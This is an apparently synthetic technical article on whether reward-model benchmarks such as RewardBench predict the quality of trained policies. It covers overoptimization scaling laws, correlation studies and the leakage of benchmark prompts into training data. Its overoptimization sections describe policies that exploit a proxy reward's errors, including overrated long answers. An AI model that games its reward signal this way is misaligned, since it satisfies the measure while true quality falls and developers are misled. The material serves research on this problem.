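# Designing reward-model benchmarks that predict the quality of trained policies

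## What a reward-model benchmark is meant to predict

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment, because a model in training writes far more answers than people could read and grade. The policy is the language model that learns from the rewards, or whose outputs developers filter using them. The overall procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect human feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimize the policy against the reward model.

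A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with responses labelled as better or worse. It tests a reward model without training a policy on it. Developers who use a benchmark to pick a reward model assume that a higher score will lead to a better policy, but researchers have often found this link to be weak.

### From preference pairs to a score

Training data for a reward model usually consists of comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, which becomes the chosen response; the other becomes the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

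P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 give 73% again, since only the gap matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version: adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. You can therefore learn very little from comparing a score of 5 on one prompt with a score of 3 on another, so benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt.

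Training minimizes log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over the pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it orders incorrectly with the same gap. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still presents this design as standard. Rewards now also come from other sources. In *Rubricon* (2026), a language model grades each response against a written rubric, and the grade serves as the reward. A developer choosing between two rubrics has much the same problem as one choosing between two reward models.

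### How the score shapes a policy

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does change them. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

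average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can be computed by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the natural log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. In practice, the penalty is subtracted from each response's reward. If the trained policy is 22,000 times as likely as the starting policy to write a response, the log ratio is about 10. Multiplying by β = 0.05, the value *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used for its main PPO runs, gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to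 stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalized problem, in which the best policy's probability for a response is proportional to the starting policy's probability times exp(r/β). Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

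r = β log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on chosen-rejected pairs.

DPO in this form needs no separate reward model, but it needs pairs, which a reward model can supply. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from the policy they wanted to train. Each reward model under test scored all 16. Its highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response at a randomly drawn rank, the same rank for every reward model, became the rejected one. The reward model has no further influence once DPO training begins. Under PPO, it keeps scoring new responses as the policy changes, so its errors have many more chances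 to affect the policy.

### Pairwise accuracy and the RewardBench format

The test of a reward model that takes the least compute is pairwise accuracy. Given pairs of responses already labeled chosen and rejected, it is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark built on this measure. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap does not matter, so scores of 5.0 and 4.9 count the same as 5.0 and −5.0.

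Before RewardBench (Lambert et al.), researchers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of old preference datasets, where annotators disagree so much that accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%. RewardBench uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason that can be checked, such as working code against the same function with a bug, or a correct mathematical solution against a wrong one. Its main dataset has 2,985 prompts in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). A fifth section collects older test sets and has half the weight of each of the others. The best open reward model in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older sets, for a weighted average of 89.0.

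Lambert and colleagues did not claim to know whether a reward model that scores 89.0 is a better choice for training than one that scores 81.6. They called correlating the scores with usefulness in RLHF a crucial next step. Later the same year, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) described measuring accuracy on a fixed preference dataset as common practice, and how well that accuracy predicts policy performance as an open question.

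### Overoptimization

Accuracy on fixed pairs may not be enough to predict the quality of a trained policy. Optimization searches for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search can find more overrated responses. Overoptimization is the point at which raising the reward model's score further makes true quality fall or lag behind.

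Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its score is the gold reward, the experiment's stand-in for true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and kept checking the gold reward. The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then declined, even as the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fit the gold reward well:

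- for best-of-N, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning with PPO, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β the later damage (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in PPO). For best-of-N, the formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so the whole improvement over the starting policy is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data also helped.

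Placing a given N on this curve requires its KL divergence, for which the usual formula is log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 16 that is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, and for N = 64 it is 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.175 nats, so quadrupling the samples adds only 1.34 nats. Gao and colleagues needed N = 1,000 to reach about 6 nats and N = 60,000 to reach about 10. These figures are comparable only within one method, because PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

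Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample to equality is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.835 at N = 16 and grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when each response is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat one. That should be true of answers a few paragraphs long, but is much less likely to be true of one-word answers.

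Different reward models have different curves, so which one is better can depend on how they are used. Suppose reward model A has α = 1.1 and β = 0.3, and reward model B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. Under best-of-16, the policy gains 0.94 with A and 0.90 with B. Under best-of-64, it gains 1.01 with A and 1.11 with B. A single benchmark score therefore can't rank A and B correctly for both uses.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then score answers so long that this is no longer true. If the proxy's score were instead true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would never lower true quality, though only part of the apparent gain would be real (half, if quality and noise had equal variances). A benchmark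 of ordinary answers can detect such noise but has little chance of detecting failures on unfamiliar responses.

They do report one result that favors tests that take little compute. Proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs seemed to hold up about equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, although the researchers call the evidence weak. All of those proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so the result may not hold for public reward models, which differ in training data and base model.

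Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with open models, then flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model and these noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 removed overoptimization under PPO but reduced performance considerably. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO-style training overoptimizes too, and fits the PPO curve to it with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

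The most recent measurements of peak gold reward come from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of training comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward under best-of-N grew in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. The paper's theory also bounds the gain by roughly a multiple of √(min(K, log M)), where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more gain and can do harm.

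### Why designers want a cheap predictor

The obvious way to find out which reward model produces the best policy is to train a policy with each and compare the results. Casper and colleagues describe this indirect test as the usual one, and as expensive and noisy. Frick and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive", so they tested only nine reward models this way. They trained a policy with each and collected 12,190 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models.

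Best-of-N takes much less compute than PPO training because every reward model can rank the same stored responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt once and ran 113 reward models over them, but did PPO training with only 17. Best-of-N also becomes compute-intensive when N is large. Coste and colleagues put the time needed to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts at about 700 A100 GPU hours.

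Running a reward-model benchmark takes one scoring pass over a few thousand stored responses. The scores should predict downstream performance, meaning the quality of the policy's outputs after best-of-N sampling or training with each reward model. To measure this predictive validity, one computes the correlation between benchmark score and downstream performance across a set of reward models. The correlation depends on which reward models are in the set and on the downstream use, so a benchmark has no single predictive validity. Accuracy matters only as a means to a good policy, and as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, a good policy often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

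The designer of a benchmark has six choices to make that could raise or lower predictive validity. The original RewardBench is a convenient baseline for each:

- The outcome to predict. RewardBench came out before its designers had tested it against any. The candidates are best-of-N, PPO and DPO, with human votes or test scores to judge the policies.
- The prompts. RewardBench took many of its prompts from existing evaluations of language models, among them AlpacaEval and MT Bench.
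- The domains. Its main sections cover chat, safety, code and mathematics, and leave out any separate test of factual accuracy.
- The models that write the responses. One easy subset sets GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model.
- The match between right and wrong responses. Some code pairs differ in one or two tokens, whereas two chat models of unequal strength can differ in length, style and quality all at once.
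- The number of candidates and the scoring rule. RewardBench has two responses per prompt and counts wins, so a coin flip already scores 50%.

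## Choosing the outcome and measuring the prediction

To find out how well a benchmark predicts policy quality, researchers must decide how to produce the policies and how to judge them. Most of the evidence on benchmark design comes from four studies that made these decisions differently. Their main correlations range from 0.61 to 0.87, but they don't all measure the same thing, and one is based on only nine reward models.

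### A reward model in place of human judges

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses a reward model as the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues did. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mix of public preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each, so some models learned from much noisier data than others. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

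The benchmark score for a pair is the share of RewardBench items on which the proxy prefers the same response as the gold model. To get the outcome, the researchers optimized a policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and compared the gains in gold reward:

normalised drop ratio = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start).

G is the average gold reward of a policy's responses. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the policy optimized against the gold model 3.0 and the policy optimized against the proxy 2.5, the ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The ratio's name is misleading, because a higher value means a smaller drop. A ratio of 1 means that optimizing against the proxy raised the gold reward as much as optimizing against the gold model did, 0 means it did not raise the reward, and a negative ratio means it lowered it. Ideally we would measure the policy's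 regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy within the same KL divergence. Nobody can compute that best policy for a language model, so the ratio serves as an estimate.

The researchers used best-of-N with N = 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty, both on the 2,733 distinct prompts of RewardBench. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Accuracy was worse at identifying the best proxy. Under PPO, the policy from the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.517, close to the 0.5 that a policy would have if it always finished second.

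The PPO correlation is not very reliable. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the PPO experiment with the same reward models and several KL penalties. With no penalty, as in the main experiment, the correlation was 0.484 instead of 0.610. It was 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 with 0.1. A difference of 0.1 between two PPO correlations from this set-up is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

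Random label flips are also unusually simple errors, whereas real reward models tend to share systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers. The researchers also tried proxies trained on different amounts of data, and others that differed in base model and size. Under best-of-N, the correlation was much lower for the proxies trained on different amounts of data.

### Human votes after DPO

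Frick and colleagues used the votes of real users as their outcome. They put nine policies, all trained with DPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. The 12,190 votes produced Arena Scores from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about ±10. On the site's Elo-style scale, a 44-point gap means the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Before DPO training, the Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower than that, although well within the margin of error.

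The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark contains human votes on pairs of responses and, separately, responses whose correctness a program can check. Its headline Pearson correlation with the Arena Scores is 0.77. RewardBench's correlation with the same scores was negative.

Frick and colleagues' negative result is a good reason not to choose among the top few reward models by RewardBench score, but it doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones. They picked popular models that already scored highly on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. The remaining differences in score among such models may be mostly noise, or may reflect developers tuning their models to the benchmark.

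### Verified answers in mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study despite the similar title, tested 14 public reward models in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Nine were conventional reward models, and five were process reward models, which score every step of a solution.

Their main measure is the degree of overoptimization, γ. A policy writes 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. The reward model picks the best of n answers for growing n, and the researchers record the gold reward of its picks, which is either correctness or the score of the strongest reward model in the set. To these results they fit the best-of-N curve from Gao and colleagues, with x for the square root of the KL divergence. Call this curve g(x), and let f(x) be the curve for picks made by the gold reward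 itself. Then

γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to the largest divergence in the experiment, which is 5.93 nats at n = 1,024.

Both curves start at zero, so a γ of 0 means the reward model picks as well as the gold reward, and a γ of about 1 means its picks bring no gain. With correctness as the gold reward and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, γ ranged from 0.416 for a process reward model from Skywork to 0.994 for a small OpenAssistant model. As long as f stays above g, γ is one minus the ratio of the two areas, which is nearly the same as one minus the normalised drop ratio, averaged over different amounts of optimization. A reward model that picked answers at random would also get a γ of 1 without any late decline in true quality, so γ does not isolate that decline, despite its name.

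Measuring γ takes 512,000 scores for each reward model and policy, far too many for a routine test. Kim and colleagues recommend it for checking benchmark designs. They compared γ with the accuracy of PPO-trained policies and found an r² above 0.7. They had enough computing power for only ten reward models with one policy and nine with the other. Their published scores give correlations of −0.87 and −0.90, which are negative because a higher γ goes with a worse policy.

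The same scores allow a comparison, not made in the paper, between best-of-64 and γ as predictors of PPO results. Accuracy under best-of-64, which takes 32,000 scores per reward model, has a correlation of 0.85 with PPO accuracy for both policies. Measuring γ takes 16 times as many scores and predicts PPO results only slightly better, so a designer could reasonably use best-of-64 as an intermediate check between a benchmark and a PPO run.

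### Test scores for 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and the prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Every reward model scored the same answers, and there was no training run to add noise, so any difference in the results comes from the reward models. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests. For the 17 reward models that they also used in PPO, the benchmark predicted the results only roughly.

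| Study | How the policy uses the reward | Judge of quality | Reward models | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | Best-of-1,280; PPO | Another reward model | 10, in 90 pairs | Spearman 0.753; 0.610 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | Human votes | 9 | Pearson 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | PPO | Verified correctness | 10 and 9 | r² above 0.7, for γ |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | Seven existing tests | 113 | Pearson 0.87 |

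The figure in the row for Kim and colleagues relates γ to PPO results, whereas the figures in the other rows relate a benchmark score to an outcome.

### What each outcome misses

Best-of-N gives the cleanest comparison between reward models, but it leaves the policy unchanged. If a reward model badly overrates some strange kind of answer, best-of-16 will reveal this only if the policy happens to write such an answer in 16 tries, whereas PPO can train the policy to write one every time.

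DPO changes the policy, but it trains only on preference pairs picked in advance. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may overoptimize more and may require a reward model with different properties, so their correlation applies to DPO and to the one base model they trained.

PPO is the most demanding of the three tests, and its results are the hardest to interpret because they depend on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the starting policy as well as on the reward model. The differences between policies can also be small. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-64, depending on the reward model, but only from 26.0% to 30.2% after PPO. On 500 problems, the best PPO policy answered 21 more correctly than the worst, so a few lucky answers can change the ranking.

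The choice of judge also matters. Human votes reflect what users like, including style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted Arena Scores for style, the scores correlated slightly less with their human-preference measures and equally well with their correctness measures. Verified correctness doesn't depend on style, but it is available only where a program can check the answer, and it gives full marks to a right answer with bad reasoning. A gold reward model can judge any response, but it has systematic errors of its own. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the proxies probably share many of these errors, because all ten models have the same base and were trained on the same prompts.

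The right outcome depends on how developers will use the reward model. If they will use it to filter answers, best-of-N performance at a realistic N is the outcome they care about, so a benchmark's correlation of 0.87 with it is directly useful. If they plan to run PPO, that correlation is at best indirect evidence of how good the trained policy will be.

### Pearson, Spearman and r²

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely points follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. One extreme point can change it a lot.

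Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. With n reward models and no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a reward model's two ranks. It ignores the size of the gaps. If policy quality rises steeply with benchmark score and then levels off without ever falling, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is lower.

For a straight-line fit, r² is the square of Pearson's correlation and gives the share of the variation in one variable that the line explains. Squaring removes the sign and brings the value closer to zero. A Pearson correlation of 0.77 is an r² of 0.59, while an r² of 0.7 is a correlation of 0.84 in one direction or the other. A reader who sees "0.77" for a correlation in one paper and "above 0.7" for an r² in another could easily conclude that the first result is stronger. Sometimes the label is also unclear, as when Frick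 and colleagues describe their figure as a Pearson correlation between rankings, which, taken literally, is Spearman's correlation.

Converting everything to one statistic would not make the studies comparable, because a correlation also depends on how varied the reward models are. Suppose that benchmark score and policy quality have a correlation of 0.87 across a wide range of reward models, with the points scattered evenly around a straight line. The correlation would fall to 0.66 among reward models whose benchmark scores are half as spread out, and to 0.40 at a quarter of the spread, even though the benchmark is equally good in all three cases.

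This probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.77. Malik and colleagues wanted a wide range of scores and trained some deliberately poor reward models on flipped preferences as a control. Frick and colleagues used only strong models. Choosing between two leading reward models is much closer to Frick and colleagues' setting.

### How certain the correlations are

Ronald Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation. It converts r to

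z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a roughly normal distribution with standard error 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and nine reward models, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for z of 0.22 to 1.82. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.22 to 0.95. The data are compatible with a benchmark that is nearly useless and with one that is nearly perfect.

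Even this may be too generous. Frick and colleagues published heat maps with 74 correlations for different combinations of metric and category, then highlighted the best-performing metrics. When so many correlations are calculated from nine data points, the highest are usually due partly to luck.

The result depends heavily on which reward models are included. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web summary of the same study by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists each reward model's accuracy on the harder prompts in the human-preference data. The Pearson correlation between these accuracies and the Arena Scores is 0.71. Two reward models named Athene, which Frick and Li had also worked on, come first and second on both measures. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.28. PPE may still be a good benchmark, but much of the evidence from this experiment comes from two closely related models.

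For the correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, Fisher's method gives a much narrower interval, about 0.82 to 0.91. But the method assumes that the reward models are independent, and they aren't. The 113 include public models and some of the 120 that Malik and colleagues trained. Those 120 came from a handful of base models and two preference datasets, and often differ only in the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Two such models are likely to have similar benchmark scores and similar downstream results, so the second adds little information. If the 113 carried as much information as 20 independent models, the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.95. The 20 is only an illustration, as nobody has estimated the true number.

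The same caution applies to the 90 pairs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, all from ten reward models. Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.87 across ten reward models, with an interval of about −0.97 to −0.52, so r² could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.94.

Narrowing the interval around the correlation of 0.77 to between 0.65 and 0.85 would take about 67 independent reward models. That is feasible with best-of-N, but PPO would require at least 67 training runs, and more if the designer repeats runs to average out their noise. The correlation is therefore least certain for the outcomes that most closely resemble real training.

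### One ranking, two impressions

The choice of statistic can change how a result looks even with the same data. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 response pairs to test whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both responses in a pair are good by general standards, but only the chosen one meets the user's needs, as set out in a rubric. To measure the outcome, the study had reward models choose among 16 responses from a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger language model grade the choices against the user's rubric.

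Ma and colleagues compare the benchmark's ranking of reward models with the best-of-16 ranking. Spearman's correlation between the two is 0.257, and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research, is 0.918. They conclude that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

Only six reward models took part in this comparison. Averaging their accuracy over the benchmark's three domains gives the following ranks:

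| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank under best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 26, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 156/210, or 0.257, which matches the published value. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the second-best results.

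NDCG hardly reflects this. It assigns points to the reward models by their downstream rank: 63 for the best, then 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. It divides each model's points by log₂(p + 1), where p is the model's position on the benchmark, adds up the results and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. Here NDCG is 86.8/94.6, or 0.918, and 63 of the 86.8 points come from correctly ranking InternLM2-7B first. If the benchmark had reversed the true order of the other five models, NDCG would still have been 0.90, even though the Spearman correlation would have been −0.14. Random orderings of six models average about 0.70, so the baseline for judging an NDCG of 0.92 is 0.70 rather than zero.

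Using NDCG can be justified because a developer who needs only one reward model cares most about first place. The benchmark did put the right model first, but a random ranking of six models would do so one time in six. Ma and colleagues compared their benchmark with two earlier sets of personalized preferences, which had NDCGs of 0.66 and 0.70, about what random orderings would give. The results were similar under PPO, where the new benchmark had an NDCG of 0.927 and a Spearman correlation of 0.371.

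Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by reporting 95% intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs per domain. These intervals show how much the accuracies might change with different prompts, but a developer with a seventh model needs to know how much the correlation might change with different reward models. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of about −0.70 to 0.88 for the Spearman correlation of 0.257, though it is only a rough guide for ranks and so few models. Adding prompts to the benchmark would barely narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only six reward models.

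## Choosing prompts: unseen, but like those the policy will face

After choosing an outcome, the designer needs prompts. Researchers often advertise a benchmark's prompts as "unseen", a word that covers three different properties:

- The prompts are missing from the reward model's training data. Otherwise the benchmark score can be too high. Suppose a reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly on new prompts and 95% on prompts from its training data. If a fifth of the benchmark has leaked into that data, the model scores 79% and overtakes a rival that scores 78% without any leak.
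- The prompts are missing from the tests that judge the policy. Otherwise the correlation between benchmark and outcome can be too high. A reward model that happens to suit those particular questions will do well on both, even if it does badly elsewhere.
- The prompts are new to public datasets. Public prompts spread in ways that nobody keeps track of, so developers can train on them without knowing it.

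### How RewardBench prompts leaked

The RewardBench paper warned that some developers might have trained on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, which supplied some of the benchmark's prompts. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert) traced the best-documented leak to a set of 80,000 preference pairs from the company Skywork, which developers had used to train some of the top models on the leaderboard. Part of the set came from Magpie, a method in which a language model gets an empty chat template and writes the user's request itself. Llama 3.1 405B had written the affected requests, many of which matched RewardBench prompts. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts. If so, the model reproduced them from memory, and they entered the Skywork data as new requests.

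Lambert's script searches for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It flags any training prompt that shares a run of 7 to 13 words with a RewardBench prompt. As many as 673 of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts had a match, 530 of them in mathematics and code. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran the script on other popular datasets and found that the problem was common:

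| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The cleaned version still has matches because the Skywork team removed them only from the worst-affected part of the data.

Word matching can flag two unrelated prompts because they share seven words of stock phrasing, and it can miss a paraphrase. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." for "A)", can also hide a match. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions models trained on benchmark mathematics problems with only the numbers changed.

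### Whether the leak raised scores

Liu and colleagues retrained their two reward models on the cleaned data with the same settings. The smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have fallen if the leak had helped. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

One plausible reason is that RewardBench's prompts had leaked without its chosen and rejected responses. Liu and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs' preferences conflicted with the benchmark's. Either way, the experiment can't isolate the effect of having seen a prompt, because deleting about 5,000 pairs also changed what the models learned. A cleaner test, which nobody appears to have published, would compare one reward model's accuracy on seen and unseen prompts of equal difficulty, using models that had seen neither set as a control.

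Wang ran an indirect test on JudgeBench, another public benchmark. Its 154 knowledge questions all tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters in the responses, which should not affect which response is correct. Four Skywork reward models lost 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points, while the company's second-generation flagship lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. Wang interprets this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark's template. However, the flagship's extra loss amounts to only 12 to 14 questions, and a model can know the template without having trained on the questions. Skywork had not released the training data, which could have settled the matter.

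Developers can also tune to a benchmark without any leak, by trying many data mixtures and keeping whichever scores best. With more filtering and some additional data, Liu and colleagues got their larger model to 96.8 on RewardBench, but wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, four policies fell below the starting model, though within the margin of error, and two of those four were trained with the two original Skywork models.

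### New prompts in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tried to avoid all three kinds of overlap. Most of their prompts are queries that had not yet been released by WildChat, a project that collects chatbot conversations that users agree to share. The researchers rated the queries' quality with a model called QuRater, sorted them by topic with a classifier, and inspected them by hand. They also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations of language models. This left about 3,000 prompts, which further checks reduced to 1,865.

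The unreleased queries make up 1,313 of these, or 70%. Another 450 come from CoCoNot, a public dataset about when a model should decline a request, and the researchers wrote the other 102 themselves. The CoCoNot prompts are all in the safety domain, which counts for a sixth of the total score. The benchmark itself has been public since June 2025, so anyone training a reward model now could include its prompts in the training data, deliberately or not.

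Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The same models were tested on both, so the drop shows that RewardBench 2 is harder. But it doesn't show that the models had relied on familiar prompts, because RewardBench 2 also has harder domains and four responses per prompt instead of two, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.

Malik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks agree less closely on other developers' reward models than on their own. They see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. A narrower range of scores could have the same effect. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.97 across 17 of Malik and colleagues' own models, but 0.90 without the three deliberately bad ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists both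 scores for eight conventional reward models from earlier work, and their correlation is 0.84. The RewardBench scores of those eight are only about half as spread out as those of the 14 models behind the 0.90 figure, which by itself would be expected to lower a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.72. On these figures, tuning isn't needed to explain the weaker agreement, though eight models are too few to rule it out.

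The same paper's comparison of 31 open reward models provides better evidence of tuning. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, average scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so a quirk in one popular dataset could have raised many of the top scores.

### Prompts like the policy's own

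New prompts may predict policy quality poorly if they are unlike the ones the policy will face. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested this by changing the benchmark's prompts while leaving the policies' prompts alone. In the main experiment, the two sets of prompts were identical. The researchers then had GPT-4o either reword a growing share of the benchmark prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category. For each share, they drew 64 versions of the test set and computed the correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio.

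Under PPO, the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. Under best-of-N, rewording had less effect.

This experiment has some problems. Both instructions told GPT-4o to make any safety-related prompt safe, so even the "reworded" test set lost some harmful requests, and about a quarter of RewardBench's main dataset is about safety. The reward models' training data also included Nectar, which overlaps with RewardBench, so rewriting may have removed prompts the models had been trained on. The 64 draws capture the uncertainty from the choice of test items, but every draw uses the same ten reward models and PPO runs.

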